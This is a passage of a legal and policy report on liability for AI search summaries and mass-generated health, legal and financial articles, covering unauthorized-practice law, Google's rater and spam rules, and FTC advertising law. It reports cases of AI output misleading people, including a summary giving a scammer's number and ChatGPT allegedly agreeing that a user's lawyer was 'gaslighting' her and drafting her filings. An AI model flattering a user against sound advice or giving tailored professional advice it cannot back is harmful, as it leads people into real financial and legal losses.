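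No medical case report or lawsuit appears to trace a physical injury to an AI search summary or a mass-generated article, though some may have gone unnoticed in medical journals or consumer complaint files. Some lawsuits over summaries come from the people or businesses they describe. The musician Ashley MacIsaac, for example, alleges that organizers cancelled a concert after an AI Overview falsely called him a sex offender, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*. The known cases in which a summary misled someone seeking help involve money or court procedure, and most lack a clear loss.

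Alex Rivlin, a business owner, searched for the customer service number of the cruise line Royal Caribbean, and an AI Overview gave him a number that belonged to scammers. He read them his card details and they charged the card, Android Authority reported. Rivlin clearly saw the wrong answer and relied on it, but he had the charges blocked and lost no money, according to Notebookcheck.

A paralegal at the English firm IPS Law admitted using Google's AI Overviews to help draft a witness statement that cited nonexistent cases, according to Legal Futures' *Law firm faces claim over £1.5m paid out of escrow*. The firm was defending a £1.5 million claim. The judge strongly criticized the statement but refused to let the other side win without a trial, because the contract in dispute was unclear. The paralegal had also used an internal research memo, so the invented cases may not all have come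 from Google.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the scholar Damien Charlotin, listed 1,058 American cases of improper AI use in court filings by the start of June 2026. People without a lawyer accounted for about 60%. An entry in the database describes an Israeli litigant whom a small claims court fined 250 shekels for two invented citations. It lists both ChatGPT and Google Search as the litigant's tools but doesn't indicate which supplied the citations. Legal errors are easy to find because the litigant gives the evidence to the court, while a patient who takes the wrong pill leaves no such document.

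Search also leaves a poorer record than a chatbot. A chatbot usually saves the conversation in the user's account, which is why Winters' lawyers can quote ChatGPT word for word. A family may still struggle to get the full record. In a suit over a killing in Connecticut, the victim's estate alleges that OpenAI declined to hand over the complete chat history, Fortune (2025) reported. A browser's history normally keeps the address of a search but not the answer, and reopening the address runs a new search. That search may return a different summary, because summaries change over time, or none, if Google has switched the summary off.

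People tend to read several pages about a health worry. A doctor treating a bleeding stomach will ask about medicines, but may not ask about online searches. The doctors in the bromide case urged their colleagues to consider where patients get their health information. Until doctors do this routinely, a hospital could treat many people injured by search summaries without recording that the summaries were involved.

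Part of the gap may be real, however. The median summary in Pew's data was 67 words, while Winters received several hundred messages that responded to his symptoms and drew on his religious faith. A long personal exchange probably creates more trust than a short general answer. Search summaries reach so many people that even a very low rate of injury would harm many of them, but nobody has measured the rate.

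### Proving the two-medicines case

The man with the bad back would first have to show what he saw. A screenshot would prove it, but few people take one before they know that something is wrong. His browser history could show the question and the time he asked it. Google may have kept a copy of the answer, and a court could order the company to produce it. Running the search again and getting the same false statement would help, but like the doctors' test in the bromide case, it would show only that the system can produce that statement.

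Reliance should be easier to prove. A receipt showing that he bought the painkiller an hour after the search would be good evidence. Google might reply that he already had the pills at home and would have taken them anyway. But he asked whether the two medicines were safe together, and someone who asks that would probably have listened if the answer had been no.

The hospital's records would prove the bleeding. They would not prove that the painkiller caused it, because blood thinners can cause bleeding on their own. An expert could compare the rates in two groups of patients. Suppose that 4 in every 1,000 people like him bleed while taking the blood thinner alone, and 10 in 1,000 bleed while taking both medicines (these numbers are invented). Six of those 10 bleeds would not have happened without the painkiller, so the chance that it caused his is 60%. In general, where RR is the risk with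 both medicines divided by the risk with the blood thinner alone:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

The probability passes 50% only if the painkiller more than doubles the risk, and here RR is 2.5. Facts about the man could lower or raise that probability. An old stomach ulcer, for example, might have made him likely to bleed even without the painkiller, or might have made the painkiller especially dangerous for him.

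To win a claim against the publisher, he must also show that the false statement in the summary came from the publisher's article, because he read the summary and probably never opened the article. The link beside the statement is some evidence of this, but not strong, because Google adds links after the text is written. If the model would have written the same sentence from its training or from another page, the article made no difference. To win a claim against the maker of the writing tool, he would also need the publisher's records to show which tool produced the article.

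Google could also argue that without the summary, the man might have clicked on the article, read the same false statement there, and taken the pills anyway. He would answer that the proper comparison is with a correct summary, which would have warned him not to take them. Whether the court finds that Google caused his injury could depend on which comparison it uses.

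## General information and professional advice

A regulated domain is a field, such as medicine, law or investment, in which the law restricts who may give advice. Almost anyone may publish general information, but advising a particular person on their own situation usually requires a licence. This distinction matters when a man with a bad back asks whether two medicines are safe together without giving his age, dose or medical history, because anyone who typed the same words could receive much the same answer.

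Legislatures rarely draw a clear line between general information and professional advice. New York's Education Law defines the practice of medicine as diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing for any human disease, pain, injury, deformity or physical condition. A broad reading of that definition could cover a newspaper column on back pain. Courts have avoided such results mainly by asking whether the speaker was dealing with a particular person.

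Giving that kind of advice without a licence is called unauthorized practice. The usual penalties are a fine, a finding of contempt of court or an order to stop, none of which compensates the person who took the advice. Even if a court found that Google had practised medicine without a licence, the injured man would normally need a separate claim, such as negligence, to recover his hospital bill.

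### A probate book and a legal program

In 1965 Norman Dacey, who was not a lawyer, wrote *How to Avoid Probate!*, a guide to passing on property without the court process that usually follows a death. It had about 55 pages of text and 310 pages of forms, and more than 600,000 copies were in circulation within about two years. The New York County Lawyers' Association took him to court for practising law without a licence. A judge fined him $250, and an appeals court barred the publisher and two booksellers from selling the book in New York.

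Justice Harold Stevens wrote in his dissent in *New York County Lawyers' Ass'n v. Dacey* that the essence of legal practice is "the representation and the advising of a particular person in a particular situation". He compared Dacey's book to a law professor's lectures, which students may use later but which do not address a problem anyone has brought to the professor. In Stevens' view, the text did not become legal practice even if a reader treated a general rule as the solution to his own problem. Time's *Probate* reported that New York's highest court later sided with him, six to one.

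Dacey had lost an earlier case in Connecticut, where he met customers, helped them fill in the forms and sometimes varied the wording. He also earned a 6% commission on the fund shares he sold them. Stevens distinguished that case because Dacey had prepared documents for individual customers and advised them on whether the documents suited their circumstances.

Software made it harder to distinguish general information from professional advice. Quicken Family Lawyer '99, a program sold by Parsons Technology, asked users questions, chose a form based on their answers and produced a completed document, according to PastPaperHero's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Comm. v. Parsons Tech., Inc*, a case summary for students. On first use, the program displayed a notice advising users to consult a lawyer, but in January 1999 a federal court in Texas ruled that selling it was unauthorized practice of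 law. According to Casebriefs, the court reasoned that even advising someone whether to file a form takes legal skill and knowledge.

The ruling lasted a few months. Texas legislators amended the statute so that the practice of law no longer included books, forms, software and websites that clearly and conspicuously state that they are no substitute for a lawyer's advice. Parsons had already appealed, and in *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology Inc* (1999) the Fifth Circuit lifted the ban because of the new law, without deciding whether the original ruling was right.

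The Texas exception is worded broadly enough that an AI tool with the required notice might qualify, although its drafters were thinking of programs that filled in fixed forms. It applies only to legal products in Texas.

### Investment newsletters and personal recommendations

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 requires people who are paid to advise others on securities to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), even if they do so only in writing. It exempts publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications of "general and regular circulation". Christopher Lowe, who published investment newsletters, had lost his registration after criminal convictions. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court considered whether the SEC could permanently bar him from publishing "nonpersonalized investment advice".

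The Supreme Court held that the newsletters fell within the exemption because they offered the same commentary to every subscriber, came out on a regular schedule and were not advertisements for shares that Lowe was trying to sell. The majority relied on the wording of the Act and did not decide the constitutional question. Justice Byron White would have decided it, and he thought a state may license someone who takes charge of a client's affairs and exercises judgment for that client, but not someone who only addresses the public.

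Courts later considered how far *Lowe* protected online advisers. In 2000 a federal judge refused to dismiss fraud charges against Yun Soo Oh Park, an internet stock-picker who said his advice was not personalized. The SEC alleged that he had also advised individual subscribers by email and in a chat room.

EU law has a more exact test, which the UK kept after leaving the EU. Investment advice means a personal recommendation about a transaction in a particular investment, such as buying, selling or holding a named fund. The adviser must either present it as suitable for the person or base it on that person's circumstances. A recommendation issued exclusively to the public does not count.

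Under the European test, a recommendation can be personal if it is presented as suitable for the user. A chatbot that tells a user a named fund is right for someone in her position could therefore be making a personal recommendation, even if it ignores everything she has said about her debts. The test covers only recommendations of particular investments, so it excludes an AI summary that gives the wrong limit for tax-free savings, however much the error costs the saver.

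The UK is also introducing a middle category called targeted support, which lets authorized firms make suggestions designed for groups of customers in similar circumstances. A search engine without that authorization could not rely on this category.

### Four cases

In the two-medicines example, the publisher addressed everyone and knew nothing about the man, so under Stevens' reasoning it gave him no professional advice. Producing forty thousand articles does not change that. A harder case would be a publisher using a model to write a separate page for every combination of age, illness and medicine. A 70-year-old with a stomach ulcer could then find a page that seemed to be written for her. It would probably still count as general information, because the publisher would not have considered her case, but she might trust it as if someone had.

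A search summary that answers a generic question is probably general information too, because the model has no facts about the person searching, even though it writes the text in response to that person's search. The *Lowe* exemption fits awkwardly, however, because an answer generated for a single search has no "general and regular circulation" and Google does not publish it in issues. A court would probably disregard this if it cared mainly about whether the advice was personal, but it might not if it read the exemption literally.

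Suppose the man had typed that he was 70, had once had a stomach ulcer and took a particular dose of blood thinner, and had asked how much of the painkiller he could take. A summary that named a dose would look much more like prescribing. An answer would likewise look more like legal advice if a tenant pasted in a clause from her lease and asked whether she could withhold rent. The Northwestern audit showed that Google does answer long, personal questions.

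*Parsons* is the closest precedent, because the program there also took a user's facts and returned something based on them. Google could point out that Parsons wrote the questions, while a searcher volunteers the facts. Its better argument would be Stevens' observation that every finding of unlawful legal practice had involved some kind of employment, express or implied, because people don't hire a search engine to handle a lease. But if courts required such a relationship, a company could give highly personal advice to millions of people and avoid the licensing rules by never calling them clients. The question remains unsettled.

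A law firm that puts a chatbot on its website mainly risks being held responsible for a wrong answer as if one of its lawyers had given it. The firm's lawyers are licensed, and a visitor who describes a dispute to the chatbot may reasonably think that the firm is advising her. She may then have the "relation of confidence and trust" that Stevens found missing between Dacey and his readers. Unauthorized practice could still be an issue if the chatbot advised her on the law of a state where none of the firm's lawyers had a licence.

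### New laws on AI that acts as a professional

California already restricted the use of titles and phrases that imply a healthcare licence. AB 489, in force since January 2026, applies those restrictions to companies that develop or deploy AI systems, covering both how they advertise the systems and what the systems tell users. If a chatbot calls itself a doctor, or implies that a licensed human is providing its advice, the relevant licensing board can take action against its operator.

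AB 489 does not require the advice to be correct. A summary labelled as AI could repeat the false statement about the two medicines without implying that a doctor wrote it. The law also does not clearly apply to a publisher that puts an invented doctor's name on an AI-written article, though California's older rules on medical titles might. False claims about a product's qualifications, such as DoNotPay's promise of a "robot lawyer", are mainly a matter for advertising law.

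The version of New York's Senate Bill S7263 before the Senate in March 2026 would have barred chatbots from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" that an unlicensed human could not lawfully give, according to Dechert, a law firm. Although the bill's official title refers to chatbots "impersonating" licensed professionals, this version also covered chatbots that did not pose as professionals. Users could have sued for their actual losses, and for legal costs if the violation was willful.

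Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains that liability would fall on whoever owns, operates or deploys a chatbot, such as a law firm with one on its website, but not on a developer that merely licenses the underlying technology. Telling users that the chatbot is not human would be no defence. The kind of notice that failed to protect Parsons in court, and that Texas then made sufficient, would therefore not protect a chatbot's proprietor in New York.

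Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) argues that the bill is too vague because courts would have to guess where lawful information ends and unauthorized practice begins. The criticism is fair, but human advisers already face the same uncertainty. The bill would make that uncertainty riskier by letting any injured user bring a claim.

It is also unclear whether New York's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) would cover search summaries. Its amended text defines a chatbot as a system that "simulates human-like conversation in response to user inputs". Google's conversational AI Mode fits that description well, but a single summary above a list of links may not.

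The bill has not become law. Senators amended it on May 26, 2026 and sent it to the Rules Committee on June 5, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), which records no further Senate action. An identical bill reached its third reading in the Assembly on June 1. If neither chamber acts before the two-year session ends, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in 2027.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

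A case in Chicago may decide whether the existing rules apply to AI. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024 and agreed not to pursue it again. A year later she wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her she couldn't. According to the allegations described by Kalish (2026) in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, she uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had been "gaslighting" her, and ChatGPT said he had. She dismissed her lawyers and went back to court without them.

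In March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI for practicing law without a license, inducing a woman to break her settlement with the insurer, and assisting an abuse of the court process (Nippon Life, 2026). According to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, the insurer alleges that she used ChatGPT to help with 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements, and then to bring a second lawsuit. The claim against OpenAI was thus brought by her opponent in the dispute rather than by the woman who received the advice.

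RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reported that OpenAI argued in its motion to dismiss that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill to apply. The company said Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool to do it. Kalish thinks OpenAI contradicts itself, since it also praises ChatGPT as a legal aid. But a book of forms can be useful without practising law, so the two positions are not necessarily inconsistent.

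Nippon Life's better reply is that it is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT. The Texas court held the company that sold Quicken Family Lawyer responsible even though the product was software, not a person. The facts also look more like Dacey's meetings in Connecticut than his book, because ChatGPT had Dela Torre's own letters and it drafted documents for her case.

Nippon Life may have chosen the weaker statute. Kalish points out that a 1917 Illinois law specifically bars corporations from providing legal services, but the insurer relied on an older law written for unlicensed individuals. Nippon Life also says that OpenAI changed its terms in October 2025 to prohibit tailored legal advice. The change might help OpenAI in later cases, but it came after much of the conduct in this one. The case was still pending in October 2026, and a narrow ruling on the older statute could leave the main question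 open.

### Constitutional limits on licensing speech

When a US state restricts advice, it restricts speech, and the Supreme Court made such restrictions harder to justify in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). The case concerned a California law that required pregnancy clinics to give clients certain information. The Court refused to treat "professional speech" as a separate category with less protection. It still allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech, and to regulate conduct in ways that affect speech only incidentally, as when a surgeon must explain the risks of an operation.

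In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court applied that reasoning to advice given to individual clients. Colorado had barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talked with her clients, challenged the law as it applied to her. The justices held, by eight votes to one, that the state could not turn her words into conduct by calling them treatment. Because the law allowed one viewpoint and prohibited another, the lower courts should have applied strict scrutiny. Few laws survive this test, which requires a state to show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

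*Chiles* weakens the distinction between information and advice, because even advice to one client now has strong First Amendment protection. Licensing survives, since the majority noted that licensing laws traditionally set the qualifications for entering a profession, which is different from dictating a professional's point of view. The majority also distinguished malpractice suits, in which a patient must prove an injury caused by a breach of the duty of care. A damages claim for an injury is therefore probably easier to defend under the First Amendment than a ban on certain answers.

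New York's bill has features of both. It would prohibit answers based on their subject, but an injured user could recover only actual losses. It would not favour one medical or legal opinion over another. Justice Elena Kagan, who joined the majority, wrote that a law restricting content without taking sides would raise "a different and more difficult question". If the bill passed, courts would have to answer that question and consider whether AI output is protected speech, which US courts have not settled.

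Chemerinsky (2026), in *Conversion therapy and professional speech*, warns that the ruling could endanger countless existing rules for professionals, and *Occupational licensing has a First Amendment problem* (2026) predicts serious trouble for some little-known licensing statutes. According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, thought a state should be able to prevent harm instead of waiting for someone to be injured and sue. Her argument is especially strong for search summaries, because most people injured by one would struggle to prove what they had read.

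### Access to justice

Opponents of strict licensing argue that without AI answers, people would often get no advice at all. Many people cannot afford a lawyer for a dispute over a deposit. In a Harris Poll cited by *Unauthorized Practice of Law Claims Against* (2019), 76% of Americans aged 18 to 54 said they would use online legal services if it saved them money. The article describes the rules on unauthorized practice as a roadblock to such services. Lawyers also have a financial interest in those rules, and Stevens suspected that Dacey's opponents had one. He noted that the record contained no evidence that the book had misled anyone.

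Defenders of licensing reply that people who need cheap advice are often the least able to recognize when it is wrong. Bad advice can also be expensive for others. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* warns that companies may have to defend themselves against more frivolous or defective lawsuits. Two recent studies cited by Kalish found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people without lawyers. That figure indicates how widely these litigants use AI, but it doesn't measure whether their filings were worse than the ones they would have written alone.

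The argument about access is strong for a tenant who would otherwise have nobody to ask, but much weaker for Dela Torre, who had a lawyer and, if Nippon Life is right, had already received correct advice from him. A sensible rule would allow for both situations, perhaps by letting AI tools explain the law and help with simple forms while holding providers liable for harm when the tools give advice on a person's own case.

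Strict licensing could also leave searchers with worse information. If search engines stopped answering personal questions, people would have to apply general pages to their own circumstances. In the Guardian's liver example, a general answer was dangerous because it didn't account for the patient's age or sex. A company could comply with the licensing rules by making its answers less specific, which would make some of them less safe.

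## Google's quality and spam rules for health, money and legal pages

Licensing law mostly doesn't cover general information, so the publisher of a false article about two medicines is more likely to face action from Google than from a medical board. Google has two sets of private rules for web pages. It uses a rating manual to test changes to its ranking software, and it can lower a site in the results or remove it for breaking its spam policies.

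### Which topics count as YMYL

Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), its manual for raters, defines YMYL topics as those where content "could significantly impact the health, financial stability, or safety of people" or the welfare of society. It sorts them into four categories: health or safety; financial security; government and society; and other topics that could hurt people. The September 2025 revision added elections and voting to the government category, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025). That edition was still current in April 2026, according to TheGuideX's *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026* (2026).

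Google has no separate category for legal pages. A page about fighting an eviction would probably qualify, because a mistake could lead to someone losing their home, while a page on the history of juries probably would not.

Google treats "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) as a spectrum. Advice on when to go to the emergency room is clearly YMYL, advice on how often to replace a toothbrush may be, and advice on how often to wash jeans is not. Raters who are unsure ask whether a careful person would consult an expert to avoid harm, or whether most people would be content to ask a friend. A question about combining a blood thinner with a painkiller is clearly YMYL.

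### How raters score a page

Raters give each page a Page Quality rating of Lowest, Low, Medium, High or Highest, with half steps in between. They first look for a harmful or deceptive purpose, then for content that is harmful, untrustworthy or spammy. A page with any of these is rated Lowest. Otherwise the rating depends on how well the page achieves its purpose, and YMYL pages have to meet a higher standard.

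Much of the judgment rests on four criteria, which Google shortens to E-E-A-T:

- **Experience:** whether the author has first-hand knowledge of the subject.
- **Expertise:** whether the author has the necessary knowledge or skill.
- **Authoritativeness:** whether people know the author or site as a go-to source.
- **Trust:** whether the page is accurate, honest, safe and reliable.

Trust matters most in Google's assessment of page quality, and an untrustworthy page scores low however expert its author is. The kind of knowledge required depends on the page's purpose. A forum page where patients describe how they are coping with treatment for liver cancer can score well, but Google wants experts to explain the treatment options and life expectancies. Anyone can make a funny video about tax forms, but instructions for filling them in should come from an expert.

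The two-medicines article deserves Google's Lowest rating, which covers health advice that contradicts well-established expert consensus and could cause serious harm. But a rater will give it that rating only if they notice the error. Google asks raters for experience as ordinary web users, not medical training, and tells them to research claims only as far as the time allotted for the task allows. A rater in a hurry may rely on the author's stated qualifications and the site's reputation, and miss a false sentence in a calm, well-organized article.

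### From ratings to rankings

Even a Lowest rating would not change the article's position in the results. Google says no single rating can move a page up or down, because people could never rate every page on the web. Google uses the ratings to help decide whether a change to its software would improve the results.

Suppose Google's engineers want to favour health sites that name a medical reviewer. They run the same searches through the current software and the modified version. Raters, who work for outside companies and number more than 10,000 according to Google, compare the two sets of results side by side. If the modified version returns better pages, Google has a reason to adopt it. Google also uses the ratings as examples of helpful and unhelpful results to improve its systems. The false article would drop only if the new software detected something about it, such as the missing reviewer.

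In May 2026, someone asked Google's John Mueller whether people were applying the YMYL label too broadly, for example to law. He replied that the guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking". Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reasonably responded that they are still a guide to the pages Google wants to rank.

### What the manual says about AI text

Google accepts AI-written pages if they are useful. Under its manual for raters, using AI does not by itself determine a page's rating, because people can make both good and bad pages with it. A page gets the Lowest rating if AI generated all or almost all of its main content with little effort, originality or added value for visitors. Effort means human work, such as building a translation service. Running thousands of existing pages through someone else's translation software without checking them does not count.

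Deception about authorship also earns a Lowest rating. One example in the manual is AI-written articles with made-up author profiles. This description fits the 18 sites that He and Govindan found crediting everything to one invented author. A false claim to be a medical professional gets the same rating.

One example in Google's manual is an article about moving babies from breast milk to whole milk. The site said it was for parents, but its terms of use said that some of its articles might be partly written by AI, might contain errors and were meant only for "AI enthusiasts". Google rates the page Lowest, partly because of those terms. In Texas, by contrast, a clear notice can protect a seller of legal software from a charge of unauthorized practice of law.

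Another example is an article on the praying mantis that starts calling the insects "praying mollies". Raters can easily spot a mistake like that, which current models rarely make, but the sentence about the two medicines would look normal.

### Spam rules for mass-produced pages

Google's spam policies apply directly to websites. In March 2024, Google added scaled content abuse, site reputation abuse and expired domain abuse to the policies (Google, 2024). Expired domain abuse means buying the lapsed address of a trusted site, such as a medical charity, and filling it with low-value pages. Google looks for violations with automated systems and sometimes human reviewers, who can impose a penalty called a manual action. A site that violates the policies may rank lower or disappear from the results.

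Scaled content abuse means generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users. Google's older rule covered automated text, but the company broadened it because it could no longer always tell whether a page was purely automated, according to *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024). The current rule applies whether people, software or both produced the pages. Its first example is using generative AI to make many pages "without adding value for users".

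The publisher in the two-medicines case is an obvious candidate for a penalty, since it turned a list of search questions into forty thousand unchecked articles. But whether a site breaks the rule depends on the publisher's purpose and the value of the pages, and only indirectly on their accuracy. Forty thousand accurate pages could still count as spam if they are redundant. A hospital website is not spam because it contains one dangerous mistake. The rule may also work poorly in a data void, because a page about an unusual pair of medicines can seem to add value when no other page answers the question.

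### Site reputation abuse and the European exception

Site reputation abuse means placing another company's content on a trusted website mainly to benefit from that site's ranking. For example, a newspaper might rent part of its website to a company that fills it with AI-written health advice. Outside content is not a violation in itself, and Google is unlikely to act if the newspaper edits the articles and takes responsibility for them.

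In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating the policy under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest online platforms. The Commission was examining whether Google gave publishers fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to its search engine, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU to probe Google policy on news outlets* (2025). In August 2026 Google changed its approach so that manual actions under the policy no longer affect results for people searching in the European Economic Area (EEA), according to its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). Google may instead rank the section separately from the rest of the site.

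The Commission's spokesman welcomed the end of a policy that "unfairly penalised publishers", Reuters reported. *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, treats the change as a cost of the EU law and gives the example of a casino page on a reputable medical site. Ranking such a page separately from the rest of the site should eventually remove much of the advantage it gets from the site's reputation, but Google says this separation is neither automatic nor immediate. The exception covers only the site reputation policy, so a publisher that fills its own site with mass-generated articles can still be penalized in Europe.

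### What the March 2024 changes achieved

In April 2024 Google said that people would see 45% less low-quality, unoriginal content in search results, rather than the 40% less it had expected, but it did not explain how it measured the reduction. The figure combines the March 2024 changes with ranking work that began in 2022, and Google published it before it began enforcing the site reputation policy on May 5. The figure also does not measure accuracy, and a search engine could remove many unoriginal pages without reducing the share of medical pages that are wrong.

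The outside evidence is indirect. Graphite found that AI-generated articles were much rarer on Google's first two pages than among new articles generally. This is consistent with Google keeping much of this text out of the top results, but the gap could also arise because older pages, mostly written by people, have had longer to attract links. Graphite's sample dates from 15 months after the changes, so it cannot separate their effect from other developments in search during that time.

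### How Google's rules compare with a legal claim

| | Google's rules | A negligence claim |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Google | Courts and legislatures |
| Who can complain | Any user can report a site | The injured person |
| What the publisher can lose | Its ranking or its place in the results | Money, as damages |
| What the injured reader gets | Nothing | Compensation, if he proves his case |

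Google can act before anyone is hurt, without proof that a particular page injured someone, and it can penalize forty thousand pages at once. The threat of losing visitors may also deter some publishers. A lawsuit over the two medicines would take far longer and might concern only one article.

Publishers have more rights under the system than readers do. Google notifies a site's owner of a manual action, and the owner can ask Google to reconsider. In disputes over the site reputation policy, eligible owners can then go to mediation. Publishers have also complained to the European Commission, which can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Digital Markets Act. Readers can report spam through a form, but Google says it uses these reports to improve its detection systems and does not promise to rule on each one.

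Legal complaints can also affect rankings. Google may demote a whole site after a large number of valid copyright complaints, and it uses similar signals for defamation, counterfeit goods and court-ordered removals. Wrong medical advice is not on the list, so the injured man's complaint would count toward a demotion only if a court ordered the article removed.

### Whether Google holds its own summaries to the same standard

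Google says that it holds the sources of summaries on YMYL topics to a higher standard, and that its spam policies cover results from its own properties. The second commitment has little practical effect on AI Overviews, because scaled content abuse requires an attempt to manipulate rankings, and Google can put a summary at the top of its results without manipulating them.

The rater manual is more relevant. Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* reports that Google added examples of AI Overviews to the manual in September 2025, but called the revision a "minor update" that left the overall guidance unchanged. Raters judge content shown directly on the results page mainly on a separate scale called Needs Met, which measures how well a result serves the person searching. Harmfully misleading information fails on this scale, and informational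 results must be accurate to earn the second-highest rating, the best that most results can get. A rater who recognized the false statement about the two medicines should therefore fail the summary.

Page Quality ratings always apply to the page behind a link. A rater checking for E-E-A-T would assess the health website that a summary cites, not the summary that Google's model wrote. The standards for summaries and web pages overlap on accuracy, but Google's manual does not apply the full test of authorship and reputation to Google's summaries as it does to publishers.

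The manual also warns that a short answer to a YMYL question "could be misleading" and that completeness may be critical. The summaries scored low on completeness in the Northwestern audit, which is hard to reconcile with this guidance, even allowing for a strict marking scheme.

Agnoli and colleagues want Google to hold summaries to at least the standards of its ordinary health rankings, perhaps by favouring academic and government sites. In their audit, summaries cited somewhat weaker sources than the top ordinary results, but the findings give little reason to expect that better sources alone would make summaries more accurate and complete. A summary's score for accuracy and completeness barely correlated with the credibility of its sources (0.10 on one set of credibility criteria and −0.05 on another, on a scale from −1 to 1).

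They also urge Google to withhold summaries, or just refer people to a doctor, when questions are too complex or risky. The case is stronger for complex questions than for risky ones. Summaries scored 76.7% on questions with the simplest marking schemes and 35.7% on those with the most detailed ones, though the simple schemes relied more on general criteria that are easier to meet. Summaries scored better on high-risk questions than on low-risk ones, even when the researchers excluded points for telling people to seek care. Withholding summaries on risky questions would remove some of Google's better answers, but also those where a mistake could do the most harm.

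## Advertising law and misleading health, legal and financial claims

Google can penalize the publisher of the two-medicines article for spam, but mostly for reasons other than the false sentence. Advertising law deals with false claims more directly. Advertisers must tell the truth and must often have evidence for a claim before making it. A magazine or health website that isn't advertising has far more freedom to be wrong, so liability depends heavily on whether an AI-written page counts as advertising.

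### What counts as advertising

The main regulator in the United States is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can stop "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Its 2022 staff guidance, *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, treats almost any method of raising interest in a product as advertising, including packaging, press interviews and social media posts. An article on a seller's own website would also count.

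The FTC's authority over advertising does not extend to independent writing. The FTC's guidance gives the example of a book called "The Miracle Cancer Cure", about the healing powers of a herb. If the author sells no herbs, names no brand and has no ties to a company that sells the herb, the FTC has no authority over the book, however wrong it is. But if a herb seller quotes the title on its website, the seller must be able to back up the claim.

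In less obvious cases the FTC weighs factors such as whether the text promotes demand for a product, whether it names a particular product, and whether the speaker has a commercial motive. The Supreme Court noted in *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983) that a commercial motive is not enough by itself. Otherwise almost every newspaper article would be an advertisement. The classification matters because the First Amendment protects commercial speech less than other speech and does not protect misleading commercial speech at all.

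### The test for deception

Under the FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2016), a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do about a product. The FTC looks at the overall impression an advertisement gives, not just its literal wording.

The advertiser's intentions don't matter. The FTC also doesn't have to prove that anyone was injured, as ANA (2025), the trade association for American advertisers, points out. If the painkiller's manufacturer had posted an AI-written page saying the drug was safe with blood thinners, the FTC would not need to show that the injured man read the page, relied on it or bled because of it, which are the hardest things for him to prove in his own case. The company also could not defend itself by saying that the AI's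 error was unintentional.

Leaving out a risk can also be deceptive. One example in the guidance is a herbal sleep aid that is harmless by itself but interferes with common medicines for anxiety and depression. The seller should disclose the interaction even if the advertisement contains nothing about safety.

A disclaimer rarely stops a false claim from being misleading. The guidance describes an acne app that promises to improve users' skin, then states in equally large type that it is "for entertainment purposes only". This disclaimer is inadequate because it contradicts the claim. A footer saying that AI wrote the page and may have made mistakes would probably be inadequate too.

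### The evidence a health claim needs

An advertiser needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. For health claims, the FTC requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence", which generally means randomized controlled trials in humans. It accepts observational studies only where trials aren't feasible and experts in the field consider the studies an adequate substitute. Customer testimonials are never enough, and animal studies aren't enough unless human trials confirm them.

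An advertiser with no evidence for a claim therefore breaks the rule even if the claim later proves true. This is a serious problem for a company that lets a model write its product pages, because the model's output is not evidence. Someone has to match each health claim to adequate research before the page goes online.

*Misguided*, a critique by the law firm Kelley Drye, objects that the FTC has been imposing a drug standard on products that are not drugs. The FTC's guidance is not binding, and a court might accept weaker evidence for a modest claim about a vitamin. But the dispute is about how much research a company needs, and a company that published unchecked AI text may have none.

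### Paid recommendations and disguised advertisements

Many health and finance websites recommend other companies' products and earn a commission when readers buy through an affiliate link. The FTC treats a financial tie as a "material connection" if readers would not expect it and it could affect how much they trust the recommendation. The website must disclose the tie clearly, and the FTC's Endorsement Guides apply this requirement to affiliate commissions.

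The seller can also be liable for what the website writes. In another of the guidance's examples, a company pays a blogger to review a supplement, and the blogger claims that it cures acid reflux. The company is liable for that claim even though it never asked for it. By the same logic, a company that pays a publisher for AI-written reviews would be responsible for any made-up health claims in them. The FTC has also pursued advertising agencies, expert endorsers and a network that recruited affiliates. Its order against Rytr was against the maker of an AI writing tool.

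Some sellers hide their involvement. The FTC brought several cases over websites that looked like news reports, in which a supposed journalist claimed to have tested a weight-loss pill. One site carried the word "Advertorial" in small print at the top of some pages, but the FTC still considered it deceptive. Language models make this kind of deception easier, because a seller can use them to write hundreds of ordinary health articles to publish alongside its product and present the site as an independent magazine.

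The FTC applies the same principle to search engines. People expect results to be chosen and ranked by relevance, so a search engine must clearly label any result that appears or ranks higher because someone paid. If a drug company paid Google to recommend its product in an AI search summary, Google would presumably have to disclose the payment.

### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

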